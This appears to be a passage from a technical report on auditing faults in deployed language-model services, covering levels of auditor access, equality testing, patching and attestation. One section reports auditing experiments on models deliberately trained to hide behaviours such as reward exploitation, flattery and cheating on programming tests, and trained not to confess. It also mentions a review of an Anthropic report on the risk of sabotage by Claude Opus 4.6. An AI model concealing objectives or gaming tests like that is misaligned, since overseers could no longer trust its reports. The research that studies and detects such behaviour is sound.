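An operator can avoid comparing one day with another by running both configurations at once. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual arrangement, in which a small part of the service, the canary, receives the change and the remainder acts as a control. If chance alone decides which requests go to which configuration, hard requests, busy hours and demanding users are spread across both groups. Any difference in quality beyond random variation is then an effect of the configuration:

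p(quality | configuration) = p(quality | do(configuration))

The method also works after a bad release, if the operator sends a random part of the traffic back to the old version. However, this leaves some users on the worse version for longer. Anthropic does not credit such a comparison with finding a cause in either incident.

Google warns that a difference between canary and control can come from the machines they run on, and that a bad canary can harm the control through shared infrastructure. It advises running one canary at a time. For the deletion bug, an operator would have had to assign each session to a single version, because a session that switched versions halfway would already have lost some of its reasoning.

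Averages can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose 5% of requests normally fail, and misrouting raises this to 25% for the 0.8% of requests it affects. The overall failure rate rises by only 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that reliably takes about 290,000 requests in each group. Sending requests at random to the two kinds of server allows a direct comparison of the 5% and 25% failure rates, which takes about 50 requests to each kind.

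An operator can start with correlations to decide which parts to compare. Tibo describes how OpenAI modelled hourly user retention using the hardware, software version, time of day and other features of requests. Engineers also ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware and found slight problems on some older machines, which they removed. The correlations gave this finding some support, but the evaluations were better evidence because they held the tasks fixed.

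Even a controlled test finds only faults that its conditions trigger. OpenAI evaluated every version of the Codex client from 0.40 onwards without finding a regression. Fitch, an outside user, says that version 0.43 introduced one that stopped the client from passing on settings that programs use to find their software libraries. As a result, some tools that Codex launched ran far more slowly. OpenAI fixed the problem in January 2026, the day after Fitch reported it and explained how to reproduce it. OpenAI's evaluations may have run on machines where those settings made no difference.

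### Why a reference copy can miss the fault

An investigator who suspects a fault in the network might load the deployed weights on a separate machine, repeat a failed request there and prepare to restore activations. If the fault is in the serving system, the separate machine may answer correctly, which leaves no failed run in which to restore activations.

The compiler bug would have been especially hard to catch this way. It depended on the batch size, on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Recording activations adds operations, so recording them could have made the bug disappear. Token selection comes after the last layer, so restoring every activation on a faulty server would still have left the wrong token in the output. BitFlipScope and other methods designed for corrupted weights would not have found the bug, because the weights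 were intact.

With the deletion bug, if the investigator gave the copy the full conversation, it would not show the fault, because the deployed model had received a version with most of its reasoning missing. A copy given the shortened version would reproduce the bad answer. Restoring activations from the full conversation might then show where the model uses its earlier reasoning, but every part of the model would be working correctly. The length limits present the same problem, since the model was following an instruction.

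Comparing the network's inputs is a better first step. Tibo reports that OpenAI compared the raw tokens reaching its inference engine across several months of software versions. The only difference was two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools, and further analysis showed no effect on performance. If the tokens and settings are identical but the answers differ by more than random sampling explains, the fault lies in the engine, the hardware or the weights. To separate these causes, the investigator needs to run trusted weights on the suspect servers, keeping the compiled code, chips and batch sizes the same, and run the suspect weights on trusted servers. An investigator outside the developer also needs proof that the tested servers are the ones users reach.

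## What an auditor can conclude at each level of access

In most of the examples so far, the investigator has had two copies of the network and permission to change either one. An auditor outside the developer has only the access that the developer or the law grants. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the effect of this limit with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them won't show which one it is, but testing them with a magnet will. Similarly, several explanations of a fault can fit everything an auditor can observe. More access helps if it allows a test for which those explanations predict different results.

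A hypothetical example shows what each level of access adds. A developer sells a model that answers medical questions for pharmacists, and updates it on 1 June. An auditor asks the model the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in May and again in June. Of these, 300 come with a long drug leaflet that contains the answer.

| Questions | Correct in May | Correct in June |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with a leaflet | 240 (80%) | 165 (55%) |
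| 700 without | 600 (86%) | 595 (85%) |
| All 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 760 (76%) |

### Outputs only

At this level the auditor can only send questions and read the answers, as any customer can. A gap as large as the one between 840 and 760 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The auditor can therefore conclude that the service answers these questions less accurately than it did in May, and that the leaflet questions account for nearly all of the decline.

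The pattern suggests that the update didn't damage the model's medical knowledge, because the leaflet questions need the least knowledge. Fine-tuning could instead have made the model worse at reading long texts, the serving software could be mishandling them, or a new system prompt could include an instruction to skim. The auditor also doesn't know whether the fall began on 1 June, because it could have begun on any day between the two monthly tests.

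The auditor can learn a little more by intervening on the input, which needs no special access. For example, the auditor could copy the relevant sentence of a leaflet to just before the question. If accuracy then returned to 80%, the auditor would know that the model fails when the answer is far back in the prompt. This is a causal finding about the prompt, but it doesn't show which part of the network is at fault.

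### Outputs and a trusted reference

If a hospital still runs the May version on its own servers and lets the auditor query it, the auditor can ask both versions the same questions on the same day. Accuracy is a crude way to compare them, because two models can have the same score and give quite different answers. More sensitive tests exist, and they need only text from the service under audit and a trustworthy reference to compare it with.

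Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from the service and from the reference. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, then compute

distance = (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

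If answers from the same source share 20 tokens on average and answers from different sources share 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. The distance should be close to 0 if the two sources are the same model with the same settings. Repeatedly drawing both sets of answers from the reference shows how large a distance chance can produce.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of cases in which the model ran at lower numerical precision or carried a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). The false alarm rate was 5%. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It caught every swap between different models except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it caught about three quarters. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps,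 even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An auditor may therefore learn little about what the developer trained the model to do from the prompts on which a change shows up.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. The test flagged 11 of them. If all 31 had served the reference faithfully, we would expect one or two false alarms.

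A flagged service need not have done anything wrong. Companies that host a model choose its temperature (how randomly it picks tokens), add system prompts and penalise repetition, often without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to ignore such choices and catch a host that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. It gives each answer the score

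z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability under the advertised model. The test first picks the temperature that brings the batch's total score closest to zero, which accounts for most effects of honest settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings tend to produce.

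On 26 apparently honest services, API-TAIL's false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues' test, detected none of the substitutions when calibrated to tolerate the same honest settings. But with ordinary user settings, API-TAIL essentially never detected when the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, answered 10% of requests.

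The two tests suit different purposes. An auditor who suspects fraud wants a test that tolerates ordinary changes of settings, but one looking for a fault may not, because a bad system prompt or a careless sampling setting could be the fault. Both tests can also miss rare faults. The routing error in Anthropic's service affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, so a sample of 200 would probably have contained one or two of them. API-TAIL can't be used on closed models because it needs the weights of the advertised model. Gao and colleagues' test can use answers saved from an earlier date instead.

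In the medical case, an auditor who got a positive result could conclude that the June service produces different text from the May version on the tested prompts, but not that the developer substituted a cheaper model or even changed the weights. To show that the weights changed, the auditor would need a record of which weights the servers loaded, preferably a hash to check against a known copy.

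### Read-only activations and logs

Suppose the developer now supplies both versions' activations on the 1,000 questions and logs of the tokens that reached the model. The tokens are identical in May and June, which rules out a changed system prompt. The outputs of twelve attention heads in the middle layers changed much more on the leaflet questions the model now gets wrong than on the ones it still gets right.

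The auditor can conclude that these heads behave differently in the two versions and that the difference correlates with failure on this set of questions. The auditor would have to intervene on the heads to show that they cause the failures. Finding the first difference between the two runs wouldn't identify the cause, because fine-tuning in the June update changed every block.

A read-only record also lets the developer control what the auditor sees. For example, a record of only the last token could hide where a fault began. Without further access, the auditor can still check whether the supplied numbers add up, as they should because the residual stream is a running sum. This check would catch a record with missing or altered parts, but not a consistent record of some other model. Report writers can also misuse a genuine record. In an experiment from *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy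 Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026), 39 of 60 machine-written reports were mostly correct but relied on internal evidence from the wrong case.

### Permission to run interventions

The auditor can now copy the May outputs of the twelve heads into the June version while it answers.

| June version with | Correct answers | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing restored | 760 | 0 |
| Twelve random heads from the same layers restored | 764 | 0.05 |
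| The twelve suspect heads restored | 820 | 0.75 |

On these questions, giving the twelve heads their May outputs is enough to recover three quarters of the loss. The same procedure on random heads recovers almost nothing, so the procedure alone does not explain the recovery. This result is much stronger than the association in the logs, and a developer could reasonably use it to decide where to look next.

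Copying the May activations still doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged the heads. Those activations came from the May weights running on the May serving software, so copying them undoes the effects of both changes. The heads might have good weights and be passing on an error that the software introduced. To attribute the fault to the weights, the auditor would need to restore the heads' May weights, keep the June software, and see the accuracy recover.

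### Weights, a clean checkpoint and the serving configuration

With the May and June weights and both versions of the serving software, the auditor can run all four combinations.

| | May software | June software |
|---|---|---|
| May weights | 840 | 770 |
| June weights | 830 | 760 |

The June software reduces the number of correct answers by 70 with either set of weights. The June weights reduce it by 10, which may be chance. A drop of that size would be unremarkable if, for example, the weights turned 30 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Restoring the twelve heads' May weights while running the June software leaves the score at about 760, so the heads were not the source of the fault.

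The configuration files show that the June software saves memory by storing cached values at lower precision for all but the most recent tokens. Reverting only that setting, while keeping the June weights, brings the score to 829. The auditor can conclude that the cache setting caused most of the loss on these questions. The twelve heads scored highly because they fetch information from far back in the prompt, where the cached values had become less accurate, so retraining them would have been a poor repair.

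At this level, errors tend to arise when the auditor applies findings from the copy to the service that pharmacists use. The developer may have supplied a configuration that only some of its servers run. The auditor can use Gao and colleagues' test to compare the copy's answers with those of the public service, but finding no difference is weak evidence that the two match, because the test misses nearly a quarter of typical changes. It would be better to have signed records of what each server loaded, along with a sample of real requests, since these may differ from the test questions.

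Even these records would have to be genuine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and describes the top two as not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The paper also proposes that audit findings lapse automatically once their assumptions stop being true. Under that rule, the finding about the cache would lapse with the next software update.

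### The five levels compared

| Access | Strongest justified conclusion | Tempting conclusion that does not follow | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Accuracy fell on these questions, mostly those with long leaflets | The update damaged the model's medical knowledge | Old and new weights compared on the same serving software |
| Outputs and a trusted reference | The service produces different text from the May version | The developer swapped in a cheaper model | A verifiable record of the weights on the servers |
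| Read-only activations and logs | Twelve heads changed, and the change goes with failure | The heads cause the failures | Restoring the heads' outputs, with random heads as a control |
| Permission to intervene | Restoring the heads' outputs recovers 75% of the loss | Fine-tuning damaged the heads | Restoring the heads' weights on the June software |
| Weights, clean checkpoint and serving configuration | The cache setting caused most of the loss in the tested copy | The same setting explains what users experienced | Proof of what the public servers run, and tests on real requests |

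### The case for deeper access, and the objections

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that auditors need more than outputs. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the system. White-box access includes weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and deployment details.

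Part of their argument is that queries can show that a failure exists but can't show that there are none, because no auditor can try every input. The result also depends on which questions the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the flaw. Their example is testing whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples and look for pandering. An auditor with access to activations could also test whether any classifier can read the user's politics from them. If none could, that would be stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way.

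Casper and colleagues also point out that an auditor with black-box access cannot study parts of a system separately, such as a model and the filters around it. The medical case had this problem, and the auditor could distinguish a fault in the weights from one in the software only at the last level of access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It also describes some advantages of black-box tests, which carry less risk than deeper access, work on any kind of model and show how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage matters a great deal for serving faults, because an auditor who received only the June weights and ran them on trusted software would have found 830 correct answers and little sign of a fault. Deeper access is therefore most useful for locating faults when it is added to ordinary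 queries.

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mention in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators can work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. Someone who audits several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Setting up safeguards takes staff time, and a long audit can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with measures common in other industries, such as expiring accounts, secure reading rooms and a staff contact for the auditor.

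Auditors also have limited time. Two outside bodies, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Weight patching every neuron can take longer than that even in a far smaller model, so an auditor with that little time would have to rely on a shortlist of neurons.

A remote interface could answer much of the security objection. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its parameters. For activation restoration, the auditor could send an instruction to copy a head's output from one run into another and get back only the new answer. This would reveal less about the model than raw activations would, even though it supports stronger conclusions. Some interventions might therefore be less risky for the developer than read-only access.

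The auditor would need some assurance that the interface carried out each request correctly. One simple check is a dummy restoration, which should change nothing. Casper and colleagues warn that some innocent-looking requests could still let an auditor reconstruct parameters, and they suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They describe designing such interfaces as an open research problem.

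### What auditors found with internal access

Experiments on hidden behaviours give some idea of how much internal access helps in practice. Researchers train a model to behave badly in a particular way, then ask auditors to find the behaviour without being told what it is. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward system. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. This result is suggestive at best, because only one team lacked the extra access and the experiment didn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data.

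In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

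| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Setting the start of the answer, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that did use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one type of model, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on the models that had the more effective training against confession. Internal tools did help in some individual cases. On one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 by chatting and 15 of 16 with one of the prompting tools.

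Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent could fail to use the right evidence even when a tool revealed it. In one case, the model's secret was that it cheated on programming tests. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

These results are a reason not to assume that internal access makes an audit better, but they are limited evidence about locating faults. The agent had to work out what was wrong, whereas the auditor in the medical case already knows that accuracy fell and wants to know why. Also, none of the tools restored activations from a clean version of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues mention one study that did use a clean reference, comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. With that comparison, an agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly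 more accurately than it could by prompting. Auditors might therefore gain more from a clean checkpoint than from internal access to the faulty model alone.

### What current commitments and laws allow

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, President Trump presented an accord that several large AI companies signed. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord is voluntary and encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Under that wording, the companies decide how much access to give.

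Anthropic has since given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The access excludes customer data and the model's architecture, which would hamper a search for faults. Without customer data, an auditor may have no real degraded runs to reproduce, and it is hard to restore an attention head without knowing how many heads there are or how they connect.

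OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will receive resources such as model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each evaluation needs. As described, this comes close to the fifth level of access.

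The individual agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" and may publicly explain what limited their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

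Goodfire's role is the closest to the methods in this report. It will use its interpretability tools on OpenAI's models during training, partly to debug unwanted behaviour, and may well intervene on activations. But ITPro reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it will be at least as much a specialist contractor as an outside auditor.

European rules go further on paper. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. This power is for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, so an ordinary drop in accuracy would probably not trigger it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators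 "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose matching these terms to black-box, grey-box (partial internal) and white-box access, but the code does not define them this way.

None of these arrangements expressly gives an outside auditor a right to intervene on a model's internals. The Commission could argue that "technical means" include a research interface for interventions. METR and OpenAI's assessors may be able to run some interventions under their agreements, but only within limits that the companies negotiated. An auditor without an agreement, like the one in the medical case, would ordinarily have only the outputs and any reference copy a customer had kept.

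## Checking a developer's claim to have found the fault

An outside auditor often starts from the developer's own explanation. In the medical case, suppose that before anyone had tested the serving software, the developer announced, "We found the faulty component and fixed it." By "component," the developer means the group of twelve attention heads, which it has retrained. The announcement contains six claims, and each needs its own evidence.

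| Claim | What the auditor should request | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The component changed | A clean reference from before the fault, and the size of the change in every component compared | The "clean" copy already contained the fault |
| It carries the damage | Recovery scores with intervals for every component tested, random components as controls, and proof that the developer chose the prompts and metric beforehand | The score is the best of many chance results |
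| It is the source | A test that restores the component's clean weights and leaves the serving software alone | The component passes on an error from elsewhere |
| The fix works on new inputs | Results on failures that the developer did not use to find or fix the fault | The fix suits only the examples used to make it |
| Nothing else broke | Answers to a broad set of questions before and after the fix, question by question | Gains on some questions hide losses on others |
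| The tested system is the deployed one | A record linking the tested weights and configuration to those in service | The public servers run something else |

In the medical case, the heads did change and pass on errors, but the cache setting was the source. The fix could still work on new inputs, because retraining might make the heads less sensitive to imprecise cached values.

### One culprit out of a thousand candidates

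Suppose a developer tests 1,000 harmless components with a test that gives a false alarm 1% of the time. The test will flag about ten of them. If the tests are independent, the chance that none are flagged is about 1 in 23,000. If the developer reports only the highest score, the result will look impressive because readers won't know that 999 other components were tested.

If one component really is at fault and the test detects it 80% of the time, the developer can expect about 10.8 alarms, of which 0.8 are real. A component picked at random from the flagged ones then has only about a 7% chance of being the faulty one.

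*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a case of this mistake. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions, because they had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests. The paper repeats the exercise with a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing about film reviews. Across 300 sentences from such reviews, many of the model's activation patterns correlate, at the usual 5% threshold, with whether the review is positive.

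The auditor needs the full list of components tested, including those that scored badly. The list should also cover abandoned attempts, because trying five metrics on four sets of prompts turns 1,000 tests into 20,000. At a 1% false-alarm rate, about 200 of those would be false alarms.

With the list, the auditor can correct for the number of components tested. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so each of 1,000 components has to pass at 0.001% instead of 1%. The auditor can also retest the ten suspect components on new prompts at the same 1% threshold, which leaves an average of 0.1 false positives. Methods that control the false discovery rate are more lenient, because they limit only the expected share of reported results that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) selects 129 features this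 way with a limit of 10%. About 13 of them could be false, which is acceptable for a shortlist but not for a claim that one particular component is at fault.

The same correction applies to intervals. If each prompt's recovery score lies between 0 and 1, a cautious interval extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of prompts and δ is the accepted chance of error. For a 95% interval of ±0.05, a developer needs 738 prompts if it named the component in advance. If it picked the component from 1,000, it has to divide δ by 1,000 and needs 2,120 prompts. Asiaee advises investigators who skip the correction to say openly that they chose the component after seeing the scores and that the interval is optimistic.

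He also deals with investigators who watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. His alternative remains valid however often someone checks the results. It can also need few prompts, because it adapts to how much the scores vary. For a group of 13 heads in GPT-2 small, it needed 102 prompts to show that restoring them recovered at least 90% of the clean behaviour, while a version that ignores the variation needed 1,875.

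The developer's score counts negative recovery as zero, which can inflate a component's average. For example, a harmless component that scores +0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the rest has a true average of 0 but a clipped average of 0.1. The auditor should ask for the unclipped scores as well.

Random controls are convincing only if there are enough of them. Even if the twelve suspect heads beat all 20 random groups of twelve, an ordinary group would do the same about one time in 21. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which studies a physics model, is an example of good practice. It uses 20 controls matched for how often they are active, sets the rule for each verdict before the final test, and keeps failed replications in the record.

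### Choices made after seeing the results

A developer can also reach a preferred answer by choosing how to analyse the data. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much difference such choices make on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. He varied seven things, including the metric, the corrupted prompts and the method of disabling components, and took every setting from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were responsible and how many components were involved.

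Two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) to late layers. Using the same metric throughout lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. Even when Mahale ignored size in the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements named different layers 27.1% of the time.

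The circuits disagreed less often than random ones of the same size, so they had some meaning. Mahale studied only one small model and one task, and searched for whole circuits in a healthy network. A severe fault in one block might give the same answer under almost any settings. But a developer free to choose the settings afterwards could probably have blamed either end of this network and cited a published precedent.

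The auditor should ask for a dated plan, written before the tests, that names the prompts, the metric and the score that would count as success. This stops the developer from choosing a convenient analysis after seeing the results. The planned analysis may still be poor, so it makes sense to ask for the main result under two or three other reasonable settings too.

### Does the fix work, and did it break anything?

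Suppose the retrained model now correctly answers 90 of the 100 leaflet questions that the developer used for retraining. The auditor collects 100 other leaflet questions that the June version got wrong, and the retrained model gets 40 of them right. Some of those 40 may not be due to the fix, because if the service picks its tokens partly at random, the June version will also get some of these questions right on a second attempt. If it gets 15 right, the retraining accounts for only about 25 of the 40 correct answers, and the score of 90 on the developer's questions greatly overstates its effect on new ones.

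Side effects are harder to rule out. The June version answered 595 of the 700 ordinary questions correctly. If the retrained version also answers 595 correctly, retraining may have changed none of the results, or it may have spoiled 30 correct answers and fixed 30 wrong ones, so the auditor needs the results for each question. Even if all 595 correct answers stay correct, retraining could still have spoiled up to 0.5% of the answers the June version would get right in general (at 95% confidence), or 5,000 in a million.

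Changing a few heads can easily affect more than the target. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) looked for groups of five heads whose removal would damage one kind of task and leave others intact. It found them in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. In two more, removing the heads damaged the target task but also had broader effects. Retraining heads is gentler than removing them, but it could also have side effects.

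A developer's statement that it found no other problems is informative only if its test could have found one. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) checks whether a model's output for the start of a text stays the same whatever follows. It accepts a clean result only if the same test detects planted faults in the same loaded copy of the model. Without that rule, the paper would have reported three models as clean when they had not loaded properly. An auditor can apply the same idea by planting a fault in a spare copy of the model and asking the developer to find it without being told where it is.

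### Yoo's test with evidence from the wrong case

All these requests produce a large file that somebody has to read. In July 2026 Yoo published a test of how well a language model uses such a file. Qwen 2.5 7B acted as the auditor, reporting on passages from AI laws and policy documents. It audited 60 policy cases under ten evidence conditions each, producing 600 reports. Across the ten conditions, the passage and instructions stayed the same and only the accompanying evidence changed.

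In one condition the auditor had only the passage, and in another it also had "surface" evidence (key sentences and notes drawn from the passage). Five conditions each added one kind of internal evidence from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, such as labelled features that were active as the model processed the passage. The other three supplied a combined package of internal evidence, that package together with the surface evidence, or a combined package from a different case. The auditor was not told that the package from the different case was wrong.

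Human reviewers scored the reports from four of the conditions from 1 to 5. A high score is good except in the last column.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

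All 60 reports with evidence from the wrong case had the maximum score for misuse, and 39 of them were also largely correct, scoring at least 4 for correctness. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor could get the answer from the passage and then cite unrelated internal evidence. It cited almost as much evidence when the evidence came from the wrong case (9.65 items per report) as when it came from the right one (10.13).

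A developer's report could take the right diagnosis from the release notes but support it with activations from another incident. A reader who checked only the diagnosis would find nothing wrong, so the auditor has to trace each cited measurement back to the run that produced it. An audit team could test whether it catches such mismatches by adding a few results from another case to the file.

Yoo's separate patching test on Gemma 2 2B shows how fragile a positive result can be. The test used questions with two possible answers and restored the residual stream at one layer and one token position at a time. For questions about how binding a rule was, restoring the last token at layer 7 gave a recovery score of 0.197 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.397), above the threshold of 0.094 that Yoo had derived from random locations. Layer 8 also passed the threshold. No location passed it for questions about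 who held authority.

The result held when Yoo swapped the order of the two answers, but no location passed with a different prompt wrapper, the standard text around each question. The original interval is wide because it rests on six pairs of prompts, and it is not adjusted for the search over 26 layers and five token positions. Yoo therefore describes the finding as narrow and sensitive to the prompt. A developer who had tested only the first wrapper could have claimed in good faith that layer 7 was responsible.

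The study is a limited guide to fault audits. Both models are small, and a larger one might notice irrelevant evidence more often. Yoo did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. The test cases were policy passages that contained the right answer, whereas a fault auditor may have only the internal evidence. The result of 39 in 60 therefore shows that the failure can happen but does not establish how common it would be in fault audits.

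### Linking the tested system to the deployed one

A fix tested on a copy helps users only if the public servers run the same system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for audit results that go out of date because the system around a model has changed, even though the weights have not. A matching hash of the weights is therefore not enough to show that the servers run the fixed system. In the medical case, the hash would match while the cache setting continued to corrupt answers.

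*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a fuller record for a different use. When a server starts, its processor computes a combined hash of the weights, the prompt template, the software that runs the model and the important settings, then signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation. An independent verifier compares the hash with a public list of approved hashes. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the weights are secret but the server software is public, so outsiders can check the code that hashes the weights and trust the result without seeing the weights.

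Attestation shows what one server loaded at one time. Requests can end up on servers with a different configuration, as happened in the routing error at Anthropic. The auditor should ask for records from every server that handles public traffic, or from a sample the auditor picks, along with a log of which server answered each test request.

Some methods check individual answers instead. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes one called TOPLOC, which stores compact hashes of the activations behind an answer. A verifier can use them to detect a change in the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, while allowing for harmless rounding differences. TOPLOC needs the provider's cooperation. The survey covers only one method that a customer can use to verify what a provider serves without the provider's help, which is Gao and colleagues' statistical test.

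According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing tests that rely on outputs either wrongly flag honest providers after a permitted configuration change or miss models derived from the advertised one. The paper proposes including the permitted configurations in the provider's claim, then testing whether any of them explains the evidence. An auditor checking a fix could ask the developer for a dated list of permitted configurations and proof that the developer tested the fix under each one.

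### How far to rely on the developer's experiments

Financial auditors have long had to decide how much to trust figures from the company they are auditing. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, treats evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Asking the company's staff is not enough on its own, and auditors also have to test whether the company's information is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. If they select particular items to examine, they cannot assume the results hold for the rest.

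These rules were written for company accounts, but they also apply well here. An auditor can learn little about the other failures from twenty that the developer hand-selected to demonstrate its fix. Interviewing the engineers is useful only for learning what to test.

Repeating every test would be wasteful, so an auditor can reasonably start from the developer's shortlist of components and add a few that the developer left out. For a long table of results, repeating a random sample works well. If 5% of 1,000 reported scores are wrong, checking 60 of them will reveal at least one error about 95% of the time. Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance includes this kind of check on a sample of the developer's own evaluations. Any test that supports a major claim by itself, such as the one that identifies the source of the fault, is worth repeating in full.

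Reviewers should identify which of their conclusions rely on confidential evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, and it assessed whether any of the five redactions mattered to its disagreements with Anthropic. Readers can therefore see where they are relying on METR's word. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had weaker terms. Companies could withdraw without any public notice, so readers can't infer anything from a company's absence from such a report.

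The value of a replication depends on what the auditor changes. Rerunning the developer's code on the same prompts catches typing errors and results that don't repeat, but it keeps any flaw in the design. Using new prompts tests whether the developer's choice of examples produced the result. Using a different metric tests whether the conclusion depends on the analysis, and writing new patching code guards against mistakes in the developer's code.

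If an auditor changes everything at once, a disagreement with the developer is hard to interpret. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. An auditor who gets a different answer should return to the developer's settings and change them one at a time before concluding that the developer was wrong.

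Sometimes an auditor can't run the model. *The Mask Is Not the Model* found that some models load only with specialised code for graphics processors, and it argues that the developer should then produce the certificates. But the auditor would be relying on the party under audit, so the remote interface that Casper and colleagues describe seems a better compromise.

### Two model findings

The findings below show how an auditor might word each kind of evidence in the medical case. The number of heads and the results on new questions are invented.

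**A finding from correlational evidence**

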